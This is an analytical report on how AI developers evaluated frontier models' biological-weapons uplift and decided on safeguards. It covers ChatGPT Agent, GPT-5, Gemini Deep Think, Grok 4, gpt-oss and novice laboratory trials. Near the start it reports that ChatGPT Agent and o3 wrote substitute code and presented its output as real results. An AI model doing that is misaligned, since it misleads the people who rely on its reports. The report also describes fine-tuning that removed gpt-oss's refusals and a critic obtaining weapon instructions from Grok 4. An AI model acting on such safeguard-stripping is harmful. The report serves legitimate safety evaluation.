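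SecureBio also tested ChatGPT Agent on tasks that required tools. It scored nearly perfectly on one computational design task. On a simulated task about acquiring a pathogen, it partly succeeded and got past an error that had often stopped earlier models. When it could not get a protein-design program to run, it wrote substitute code and presented the output as real results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same.

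Two virologists then spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the Agent. They found its citations more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find. The Agent could also help with background knowledge, experimental design and practical advice in a single exchange, which matters for projects that require many kinds of help in sequence.

### The seven experts and the novice quizzes

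OpenAI also invited seven experts with backgrounds relevant to biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They thought its answers to knowledge and protocol questions were close to a subject expert's. It was weaker at carrying out tasks itself, partly because of incomplete responses and technical faults.

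The experts saw the greatest benefit for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. They worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying, but believed that someone less experienced, such as an undergraduate with some biology, would still need practical skills and the ability to tell good advice from bad. Some of the Agent's mistakes could have led even a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

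These reservations matter for the High threshold, which concerns people with only a basic relevant technical background. The experts described a model that greatly helps people somewhat above that level and might help a determined person at it. Their ratings came from a survey with no comparison group, so they reflect how useful the experts thought the model would be and don't measure how much better anyone did with it.

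OpenAI ran a trial with novices to test its safeguards. Contractors with science or engineering backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on biological threats, one about a toxin and one about a bacterium. For one quiz they could use search engines and other ordinary resources, and for the other they could also use ChatGPT Agent.

| Quiz | Without ChatGPT Agent | With ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
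| Toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Bacterium | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI found no evidence that the Agent improved scores by more than 0.6 standard deviations, the company's benchmark for a large effect. A smaller benefit on the toxin quiz is still possible. More importantly, the participants used a version with safeguards, which blocked much of the information the helpful-only version would have provided. The trial therefore can't show whether the model without safeguards had reached High, and OpenAI did not use it to decide that.

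### How OpenAI made the decision

According to its system card, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as High on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI describes the group as a "cross-functional team of internal leaders", and a safety committee of the board oversees the decisions the group advises on. For a high-risk launch, the group may advise OpenAI to delay the release, limit who can use the model or turn off some features.

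The group first had to decide whether to recommend treating the Agent as High. After it recommended High, OpenAI wrote a Safeguards Report describing protections that included a two-tier monitor, and the group concluded from the report that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Neither the report nor a formal conclusion about safeguards had been required for o3, because the group had placed that model below High in April. Outsiders also tested the Agent's safeguards before the launch, but the group that gave the final advice was internal.

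In its published explanation, OpenAI summarizes why it acted but does not say which results the group considered most important or whether its members disagreed. OpenAI uses preset scores as a first sign that a model may have crossed a threshold, but the ChatGPT Agent card does not give the score that would have indicated High for any of its biology tests.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, used more forceful language than the card. He wrote that in 2024 models might have offered only what a search could find, but that this was "definitely not true today". His post appears in the Fortune article *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025). Barak conceded that OpenAI could not say for sure that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm, but he thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

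Barak argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so safety depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skills. He thought ChatGPT Agent could narrow the gap in knowledge if it had no safeguards. The seven experts' findings support him on that point but also suggest that the gap in laboratory skills would remain. His claim about search goes further than the published evidence. Most of the tests compared the Agent with experts or other models. The quizzes compared it with ordinary search, but only with its safeguards on, and the results showed no clear benefit.

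### Whether small gains add up to a crossing

OpenAI's main argument was that ChatGPT Agent was an incremental improvement on models that "were already on the cusp of High capability classification". Although "each recent increase in capability may appear minor" on its own, OpenAI believed that "steps like these can move the model across the High capability threshold".

Comparing each model only with the one before it can miss gradual improvement, a weakness Anthropic had also warned about when it tested Claude Opus 4. Suppose four successive models score 40%, 43%, 46% and 49% on a test, and each score has a margin of error of 4 points. The margin on the difference between any two scores is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. Each model's 3-point gain over its predecessor is within that margin, but the 9-point gain from the first model to the last exceeds it.

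The argument also fits OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline, because all gains since then count together, even if users would barely notice the latest one. Small gains are also easy to miss. OpenAI acknowledges that its confidence intervals reflect only how a model's answers vary between attempts, not the choice of questions, so they can make small tests look more precise than they are.

But the argument does not establish when the total improvement became large enough. OpenAI could have made the same argument about o3 in April, when it had already twice described its models as on the cusp, or about the model after ChatGPT Agent. To date the crossing, OpenAI would have needed to choose a fixed starting point and say in advance how much total improvement would count.

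Judging by the published scores, July seems an odd time for the accumulated gains to have become too large. The biggest recorded jump on the virology questions, 21 points, was between GPT-4o and deep research, and ChatGPT Agent brought no further gain. Between February and July, the best score rose by less than 14 points on the protocol questions and by no more than 8 on tacit knowledge. Much of the progress on these tests had happened before OpenAI judged o3 to be below High. The better explanation based on capability comes from SecureBio's testers, who said the Agent could find and combine information in ways that earlier models could not. That would be a new kind of help rather than an accumulation of small gains.

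The threshold is also too vague to date a crossing precisely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the definition of High does not make clear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a threat or all of them. A model might meet the first standard years before the second. OpenAI also words the threshold inconsistently. The framework refers to helping novices "create known biological or chemical threats", whereas the ChatGPT Agent card refers to helping a novice "create severe biological harm". Someone could create such a threat without managing to harm many people with it, so a lack of definitive evidence that a model meets the card's standard leaves open whether it meets the framework's.

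OpenAI's argument supports taking precautions better than it shows that a model has crossed the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, *H* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *B* the burden of using them. The safeguards are worth using once *p* × *H* is greater than *B*. Each small gain in capability raises *p*, and if *H* is very large, it can make sense to act while *p* is still low. However, the date then depends partly on *B*, which falls as the safeguards become ready to use, so it need not coincide with any notable change in the model's abilities.

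### GPT-5 and the models that follow it

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, it treated gpt-5-thinking as High, again without definitive evidence. It wrote that the model "remains on the cusp of being able to reach this capability", and this time said it was acting "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". In July, OpenAI had used "on the cusp" for the models that came before ChatGPT Agent, which suggested that the Agent might have moved past that point, but three weeks later it used the same phrase for the newer gpt-5-thinking.

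The test results explain why OpenAI did not claim more. On OpenAI's own tests, o3 still scored highest on tacit knowledge, and ChatGPT Agent still scored highest on the protocol questions. On TroubleshootingBench, a new OpenAI test, gpt-5-thinking came first, one point ahead of o3. The test has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols that experts had used themselves and that were not available online.

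SecureBio ran each of its benchmarks ten times and found little difference between gpt-5-thinking and o3:

| Benchmark | Human experts | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.6% | 42.0% ± 0.9 | 41.4% ± 1.7 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 30.8% | 58.3% ± 2.1 | 53.7% ± 3.2 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.4% | 49.2% ± 2.1 | 48.0% ± 1.3 |
| World-Class Biology | No score published | 44.1% ± 3.3 | 47.6% ± 2.9 |

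The ± figures are standard deviations across the runs. The helpful-only versions also had similar scores on a long virology design task, with 0.825 for gpt-5-thinking and 0.830 for o3. On a laboratory automation task, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.15 and o3 scored 0.22, about the same as people.

These results also show that the helpful-only version of a model is not always the most capable one. On the human pathogen test, the helpful-only o3 scored 46.0%, twelve points lower than the ordinary version. SecureBio saw few or no refusals on these benchmarks, so safety training was not lowering the ordinary version's scores. A company that tested only the helpful-only model would have underestimated o3's knowledge.

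OpenAI had placed o3 below High in April and again in June, but in August it treated gpt-5-thinking as High, even though the two models had almost the same biology scores. These scores therefore can't explain the different classification. OpenAI expected later versions of gpt-5-thinking to be more capable and wanted the safeguards running before they arrived. It also treated gpt-5-thinking-pro as High, a setting that does more computation in parallel and can score higher on some tests.

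This reasoning also applies to GPT-5's successors. If OpenAI treats a model as High because its successors may be more dangerous, it has no reason to remove the safeguards when a successor does no better on the tests. In its explanation for GPT-5, OpenAI also does not identify any result that would lead it to classify a later model below High.

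## Google's alert threshold and releases with no declared crossing

Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide whether to treat a new model as over their threshold. Google DeepMind's alert threshold gives it an intermediate step, so it can add safeguards at release and say months later whether the model has reached the critical level, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

### What Google found in Deep Think

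Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. It differed enough from Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests. Google tested a preliminary version without the new safeguards and reported the results on 1 August in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry benchmark in the card. Its answers to open-ended questions were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate, but they did not consistently get a user through all the key bottleneck steps.

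Fifteen expert red-teamers, eight from inside Google and seven from outside, worked through attack scenarios with Deep Think, then estimated how much it would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but judged that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google DeepMind named this judgement, along with the model's general capabilities, as the main reason for finding that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold. It published no CBRN score that would have triggered the alert, so an outsider cannot tell how far above the threshold the model was.

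Independent testers were less impressed. In their interim results, the model gave specific and sometimes actionable help, but it also made errors that only an expert would notice, so an attacker without that expertise might follow bad advice.

Google concluded that it needed more study to decide whether Deep Think had reached the critical level. Meanwhile, it released the model with rate limits and measures to block dangerous answers. An automated system flagged possible misuse for human reviewers, and Google could disable abusive accounts. Its security for the model's weights already met the level its framework recommended. Google's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a written safety case before the launch.

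These steps resemble what Anthropic and OpenAI did after their declarations, but Google disclosed fewer details. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Google did not say whether it used classifiers to block harmful outputs.

### A verdict under a new definition

In November 2025, Google DeepMind cleared Deep Think in one sentence of its Gemini 3 Pro report and did not describe the analysis behind that decision.

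In September, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its critical levels to identify the threats that needed the strictest treatment. The CBRN level had previously concerned a substantial increase in a low-resourced actor's *ability* to cause mass casualties. It now covers actors with low to medium resources and depends on whether the model's help would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

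The new wording includes more people but requires a different kind of evidence. If a model doubles a group's chance of a successful attack from 0.1% to 0.2%, that is a large relative increase in the group's ability. But the added expected harm also depends on how many such groups would try and how many people an attack would hurt, so it could be large or small. Google admits that such estimates are highly uncertain because historical data is so scarce.

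Under the new framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, although it was newer than Deep Think. It did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench and about the same on SecureBio's virology test, so its multiple-choice scores don't explain the result. The red-teaming offers some explanation, since experts found that Gemini 3 Pro gave minimal uplift over the web and mostly saved time. Outside testers thought it could save time for people with technical training but was of little use to others, and sometimes made things worse for them.

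Google may therefore have had good reason to clear Gemini 3 Pro. But it changed both the model and the standard, and did not report how Deep Think would have fared under the new definition. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the change from "alert" to "no alert" came from the new definition rather than the evidence.

Google kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro anyway. In February 2026 it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with the safeguards still active, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary. In April Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" to its framework in certain domains, alongside the critical levels. Google's position is now close to Anthropic's, since its safeguards no longer depend on a finding about the particular model, although Google did eventually announce a finding on the model that had triggered the alert.

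### Grok 4's launch

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4, a reasoning model, on 9 July 2025, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, Google DeepMind listed Grok 4 at 25.4% without tools, compared with 20.3% for o3 and 34.8% for Deep Think. Musk claimed during xAI's hour-long demonstration that the model was better than "Ph.D. level in everything", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

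xAI published no safety report with Grok 4. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said in response to criticism that the company had run "dangerous capability evals", but gave no results. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, also quotes Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, who called the omission "reckless" and wondered whether the results would have warranted extra safeguards. His question was fair, and nobody outside xAI could answer it at the time.

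xAI had set itself a standard in February. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), the company intended to build adequate safeguards into Grok before releasing it generally. It also suggested 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test as an example of a threshold, below the expert average. The draft left it unclear whether this limit applied to what a model could do or to what it would still do with safeguards on.

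xAI published the test results for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the launch, in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). It had tested the model without safeguards, using only text questions. The table also includes Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model that xAI described a month later in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Human experts | Grok 4, for developers | Grok 4, on the web | Grok 4 Fast |
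|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 22.1% on the full test | 60% | 71% | 54.5% |
| BioLP-Bench: finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol | 38.4% | 47% | 44% | 39.0% |
| WMDP-Bio: multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | No score published | 87% | 88% | 85.2% |

The virology comparison is inexact because the experts' average comes from a test that includes images, but the gap is large. xAI called biology its "area of highest concern" and wrote that Grok 4's abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines". OpenAI had made no comparable claim about ChatGPT Agent. Yet xAI judged that Grok 4's overall risk of malicious use was low because of its safeguards.

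xAI never declared a crossing because its policy contained no biological capability threshold. In its Risk Management Framework, published on the same day as the card, xAI (2025) identified five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon and promised filters to stop its models from giving substantial help with them. It set a limit on behaviour, requiring a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal test developed with SecureBio.

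Always filtering dangerous help spares a developer from having to settle whether a model is just above or just below a threshold, but safety then depends on the filters. A limit of one in 20 is loose for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and the true rate may be much lower. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of its harmful test questions, even with jailbreaks, but those questions covered crime in general, not only weapons.

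*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a September 2025 LessWrong essay, disputes that these protections worked. According to the essay, Grok 4 had "no meaningful safety guardrails" in July. After xAI published its card, the model still complied with a plain request for instructions on making a chemical weapon, but it refused a week later. This was one critic's informal check of a chemistry request, so it does not show how well the biological filters worked. However, it suggests that the safeguards in the card were not fully effective when xAI described them. The essay also criticises xAI for reporting no expert attempts to break the filters and no plan for detecting and responding to misuse.

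xAI did not give a date for when it switched the filters on. Taken together, the published record contains no evidence of any specific biological safeguard on Grok 4 at launch, and only the company's own figures for those it had in August.

Later releases kept the filters. By November, xAI was training them on a mix of real and artificial requests and using Grok to generate attacks on them, according to its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The card for Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, has a chapter on biological and chemical capabilities, with a longer list of tests that includes two versions of the virology test.

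### Why output safeguards fail on open weights

xAI could add filters in August because Grok 4 ran on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer's classifiers and monitoring don't operate and there is no account to ban. If the developer later discovers that the model is more dangerous than it thought, it cannot recall the copies.

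Refusal training remains in a model when its weights are released, because it is part of what the model has learned, but more training can undo it. People have made "uncensored" versions of many open models, and OpenAI did the same to one of its own to see what an attacker would gain.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

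First they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained it on biology and on using a web browser, with the same in-house methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

The retrained model was about as capable as o3, or slightly less so. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols. On four outside tests from SecureBio, its average was similar to o3's. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even this version had not reached High, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025).

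This is a much better test for an open model than the usual one, which counts how often the released version refuses. Its main weakness is that it may underestimate what others could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their biology data was limited and their tools basic, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on documents OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI had roughly halved several of its biology datasets, but this seems to have made little difference, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had no such reduction.

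The conclusion also depends on how OpenAI treated o3. The company could release gpt-oss because it was no better than o3, which was below High, yet in the same month it treated gpt-5-thinking as High even though its biology scores were close to o3's. GPT-5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could add safeguards and still sell it. Safeguards on gpt-oss would not have held, so treating it as High would probably have meant not releasing it. That explains the different decisions, but it also means that OpenAI was less cautious with gpt-oss, which it could not withdraw after release, than with GPT-5.

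OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to what was already available. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the released version. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against relying on this comparison alone, because small gains can add up across open releases too.

### DeepSeek and other open models

Little evidence has been published on the biological abilities of other open reasoning models, and some of it comes from the same tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported no biological or chemical evaluation of its R1 model, according to the July comparison in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). On SecureBio's tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored only about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528, an updated version of R1, when R1-0528 could browse the web. That puts R1-0528 within a few points of o3.

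SecureBio designed these tests but ran them with OpenAI, which had an interest in how its model compared, so they are not fully independent. Their main bias probably makes R1-0528 look weaker than it is, because Wallace and colleagues gave only their own model the worst-case training and expected most other differences in set-up to favour it too. The same bias probably affects OpenAI's own tests of Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Kimi K2 matched the retrained gpt-oss on tacit knowledge without any special training. SecureBio had finished its analysis before those two models came out.

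### What a four-month lag means for biology

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. The gpt-oss results are consistent with that. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and in August a retrained version of gpt-oss, its open model, had an average similar to o3's on SecureBio's tests, though the retraining required methods that few outsiders have.

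The estimate is about general capability, but it gives some reason to expect open models to catch up in biology too, because gpt-oss and o4-mini were about equal in both. An average lag doesn't show how far behind open models are on a particular skill, such as troubleshooting a failed experiment, where the retrained gpt-oss improved but still trailed experts. It also can't show that an open model has crossed a biological threshold, since the developers couldn't establish that for their own closed models even with far more direct tests.

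For someone seeking dangerous help, the practical lag may also be shorter than four months. Epoch compares models' capabilities, but safeguards limit what a closed model will do for that person, and further training can remove an open model's safeguards. If the closed model's safeguards hold, the older open model may already be more useful to that person.

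## Whether the test results mean real help to novices

The biological thresholds concern what a novice could do with a model's help, but most of the evidence behind the 2025 declarations comes from the models' written answers. A high score means a more capable novice only if the model's advice is right for real problems as well as test questions, and the novice knows what to ask, notices wrong answers and can carry out the advice by hand. The novice must also do this for many tasks in a row, with suitable materials and a laboratory.

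Developers had tested models' own abilities far more than how much the models helped novices. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) compared the biological evaluations of eight developers. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found only one human uplift trial at seven companies, Anthropic's planning trial. Ho and Berg mention one other trial, also text-based, of Meta's older Llama 3.

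### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

Ho and Berg consider SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about real risk than the other common question sets. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which ask how to fix problems in complicated laboratory work and often include an image. They aimed for practical problems whose answers are not on the internet, and many questions depend on tacit knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry it out from start to finish.

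*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's format, in which each question comes with four to ten statements and test-takers must pick out all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 42.0% in SecureBio's runs. According to METR (2026), o3 beat 94% of the virologists.

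This scoring makes the gap look larger than it is, because one wrong judgement loses the whole question. Suppose a question has six statements and each is judged independently. Someone who judges 78% of statements correctly will get roughly 22% of the questions right (0.78⁶), and someone who judges 86.5% correctly will get 42% (0.865⁶). On these assumptions, a lead of eight or nine percentage points in accuracy on individual statements would produce a score nearly twice the experts'.

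The low expert average also doesn't mean that virologists usually fail in the laboratory, where they can look at the sample, ask a colleague or try again the next day. A model that outscores them has done better at answering timed written questions, which is a real achievement but not the same as being better at virology.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that experts averaged 21.1% on the text-only questions, so images are not the main reason the test is hard for people. This makes xAI's comparison for Grok 4, which used only those questions, fairer than it first appeared.

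There are good reasons to doubt that the models' lead on these tests carries over to beginners. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write test questions in technical language. The model therefore receives a clear description with the relevant facts already selected. A novice may not realise that anything has gone wrong, or may describe it so vaguely that the model answers a different question. Real evidence is also messier than test material. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that existing tests, which use images chosen for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of daily laboratory work, and it introduced a set of 100 routine tasks for that reason.

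### The argument over tacit knowledge

Ho and Berg mainly object that a written test cannot show whether a model helps someone acquire the tacit knowledge that comes from physical practice, such as the feel for a technique. Written tests also provide little evidence about access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

They also object to how little developers publish. For example, outsiders cannot see the rubric for Anthropic's planning trial or the range of possible scores. Developers have some reason to hide details that could help an attacker, but publishing the range of scores would be unlikely to do so.

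Even so, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. They thought the evaluations gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but made the possibility too plausible to rule out. They also thought sceptics might be overstating the importance of manual skills, since virologists do not seem to rank these far above other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

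The sceptics' position had been stronger a few months earlier. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet alone. It also stressed that information is only one part of an attack, because someone must still make and release a biological agent before anyone is harmed.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue the opposite in a paper for RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They say safety assessments give false comfort by treating tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. From this case and past efforts to document virus production, they identify elements of technical success that a language model can put into words. They then questioned three models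 from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

If Brent and McKelvey are right, the declarations of 2025 came late, since these models were older than any a developer had declared. They make a fair point that people can write down more laboratory know-how than the phrase "tacit knowledge" suggests. But their test covers only the written guidance, so it does not show that a novice could follow it. The bomb-maker is weak evidence too, because one success doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed, and chemical synthesis calls for different skills from growing a virus. A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), still counts limited tacit knowledge and experimental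 skill as significant barriers for non-experts.

### Novices with models on written tasks

Models help novices a great deal on written tests. Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave novices questions from eight biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several models, among them o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also scored above the expert average on three of the four benchmarks that had one.

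Few people took part. Ten people without a scientific background did the multiple-choice and short written tasks, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding and agentic tasks, usually one task each.

The study also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a written test, a person can copy the model's answer, so much of the fourfold gain may simply be the model's own score, lowered by novices' mistakes in using the model. Growing a cell culture takes more than copying an answer, so the gain may not carry over to lab work.

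In a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also checked in a laboratory that protocols written by models could work. This is better evidence than a quiz score because it tests whether the advice is sound, but it doesn't show whether the person who obtained the protocol could carry it out.

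### Laboratory trials

The first laboratory studies were too small to answer that question. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had only eight participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes another small study, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days trying to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use OpenAI's o1.

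On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. An expert also helped people who got stuck, which would have narrowed any gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift but do not claim to have measured it. The pilot's most useful findings were about the models. An earlier version with video and audio repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none, and o1's answers were so detailed that reading them slowed people down.

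Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial at Active Site, the research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories. From June to August 2025, 153 people worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The team blocked all known AI tools for the internet group, including the summaries in search engines, which brings the comparison closer to the older baselines in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds.

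People in the model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The models included Claude Opus 4 and, from its release in August, GPT-5. The trial therefore tested some models that their developers had treated as over a threshold.

The tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. Participants received a goal and no protocol, so they had to choose the methods and materials themselves. Assessors judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

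The table combines the result for the core tasks with the figures for each task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
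| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, and people with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture difference was significant: 80% of those with models succeeded, against 63% of those without. But Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so one significant result in a subset is weak evidence. There is a more consistent sign of help when the results are divided into smaller steps. A larger share of the model group reached each of the 22 steps except the last step of assembling DNA.

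The same few people tended to succeed at all the core tasks. Participants could attempt virus production only after growing cells successfully, so completing the core tasks meant succeeding at both DNA assembly and virus production. If success at these two were independent, the percentages in the table imply that about two people in each group would have managed both. The actual numbers were five and four. Some novices were evidently much better at laboratory work than others, with or without a model. If the people who would try to make a weapon are unusually able or persistent, the average novice is a poor guide to the danger.

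The AI Security Institute has made a stronger claim about laboratory work, that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM" (quoted in Transformer). In Active Site's trial, five novices completed the core tasks without an LLM, so a success with one does not by itself show what the model added. The institute also reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models are up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. If so, a model may be a better adviser than a specialist, and the remaining question is how much any adviser can help a beginner.

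### Why the models helped so little

The records of what participants asked suggest that Active Site's result reflects flawed advice from the models, not just novices' lack of tacit knowledge. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

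Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' transcripts. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This also counts against Brent and McKelvey, who thought that weaker models from 2024 were already accurate enough. An expert who knows what a right answer looks like may steer a model towards it, but a novice has to rely on whatever answer the model gives.

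The cell culture results also weaken the tacit-knowledge argument. Experts had expected this task to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. Anthropic had seen the same thing in its pilot, though with much easier tasks.

Some of the shortfall came from how people used the models. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. But people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a task teaches things that text does not. People with models lost confidence in them between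 weeks two and eight, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

### How much uplift the result leaves open

So few people completed the core tasks that the headline comparison is fragile. Two more successes in the model group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the other group's. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the model cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

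Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%. A developer could not use a trial like this to clear a model, because it would probably miss an effect that many people would find alarming.

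After seeing how few people had finished, the team combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get more out of the data. They estimated that language models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The team had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered result, but other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar estimates.

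These figures make a very large effect unlikely. All the intervals end below the 2.8× bar used in Anthropic's planning trial. The company had first derived that bar for a real-world trial. Taken at face value, the laboratory result would have put the mid-2025 models on the safe side of it.

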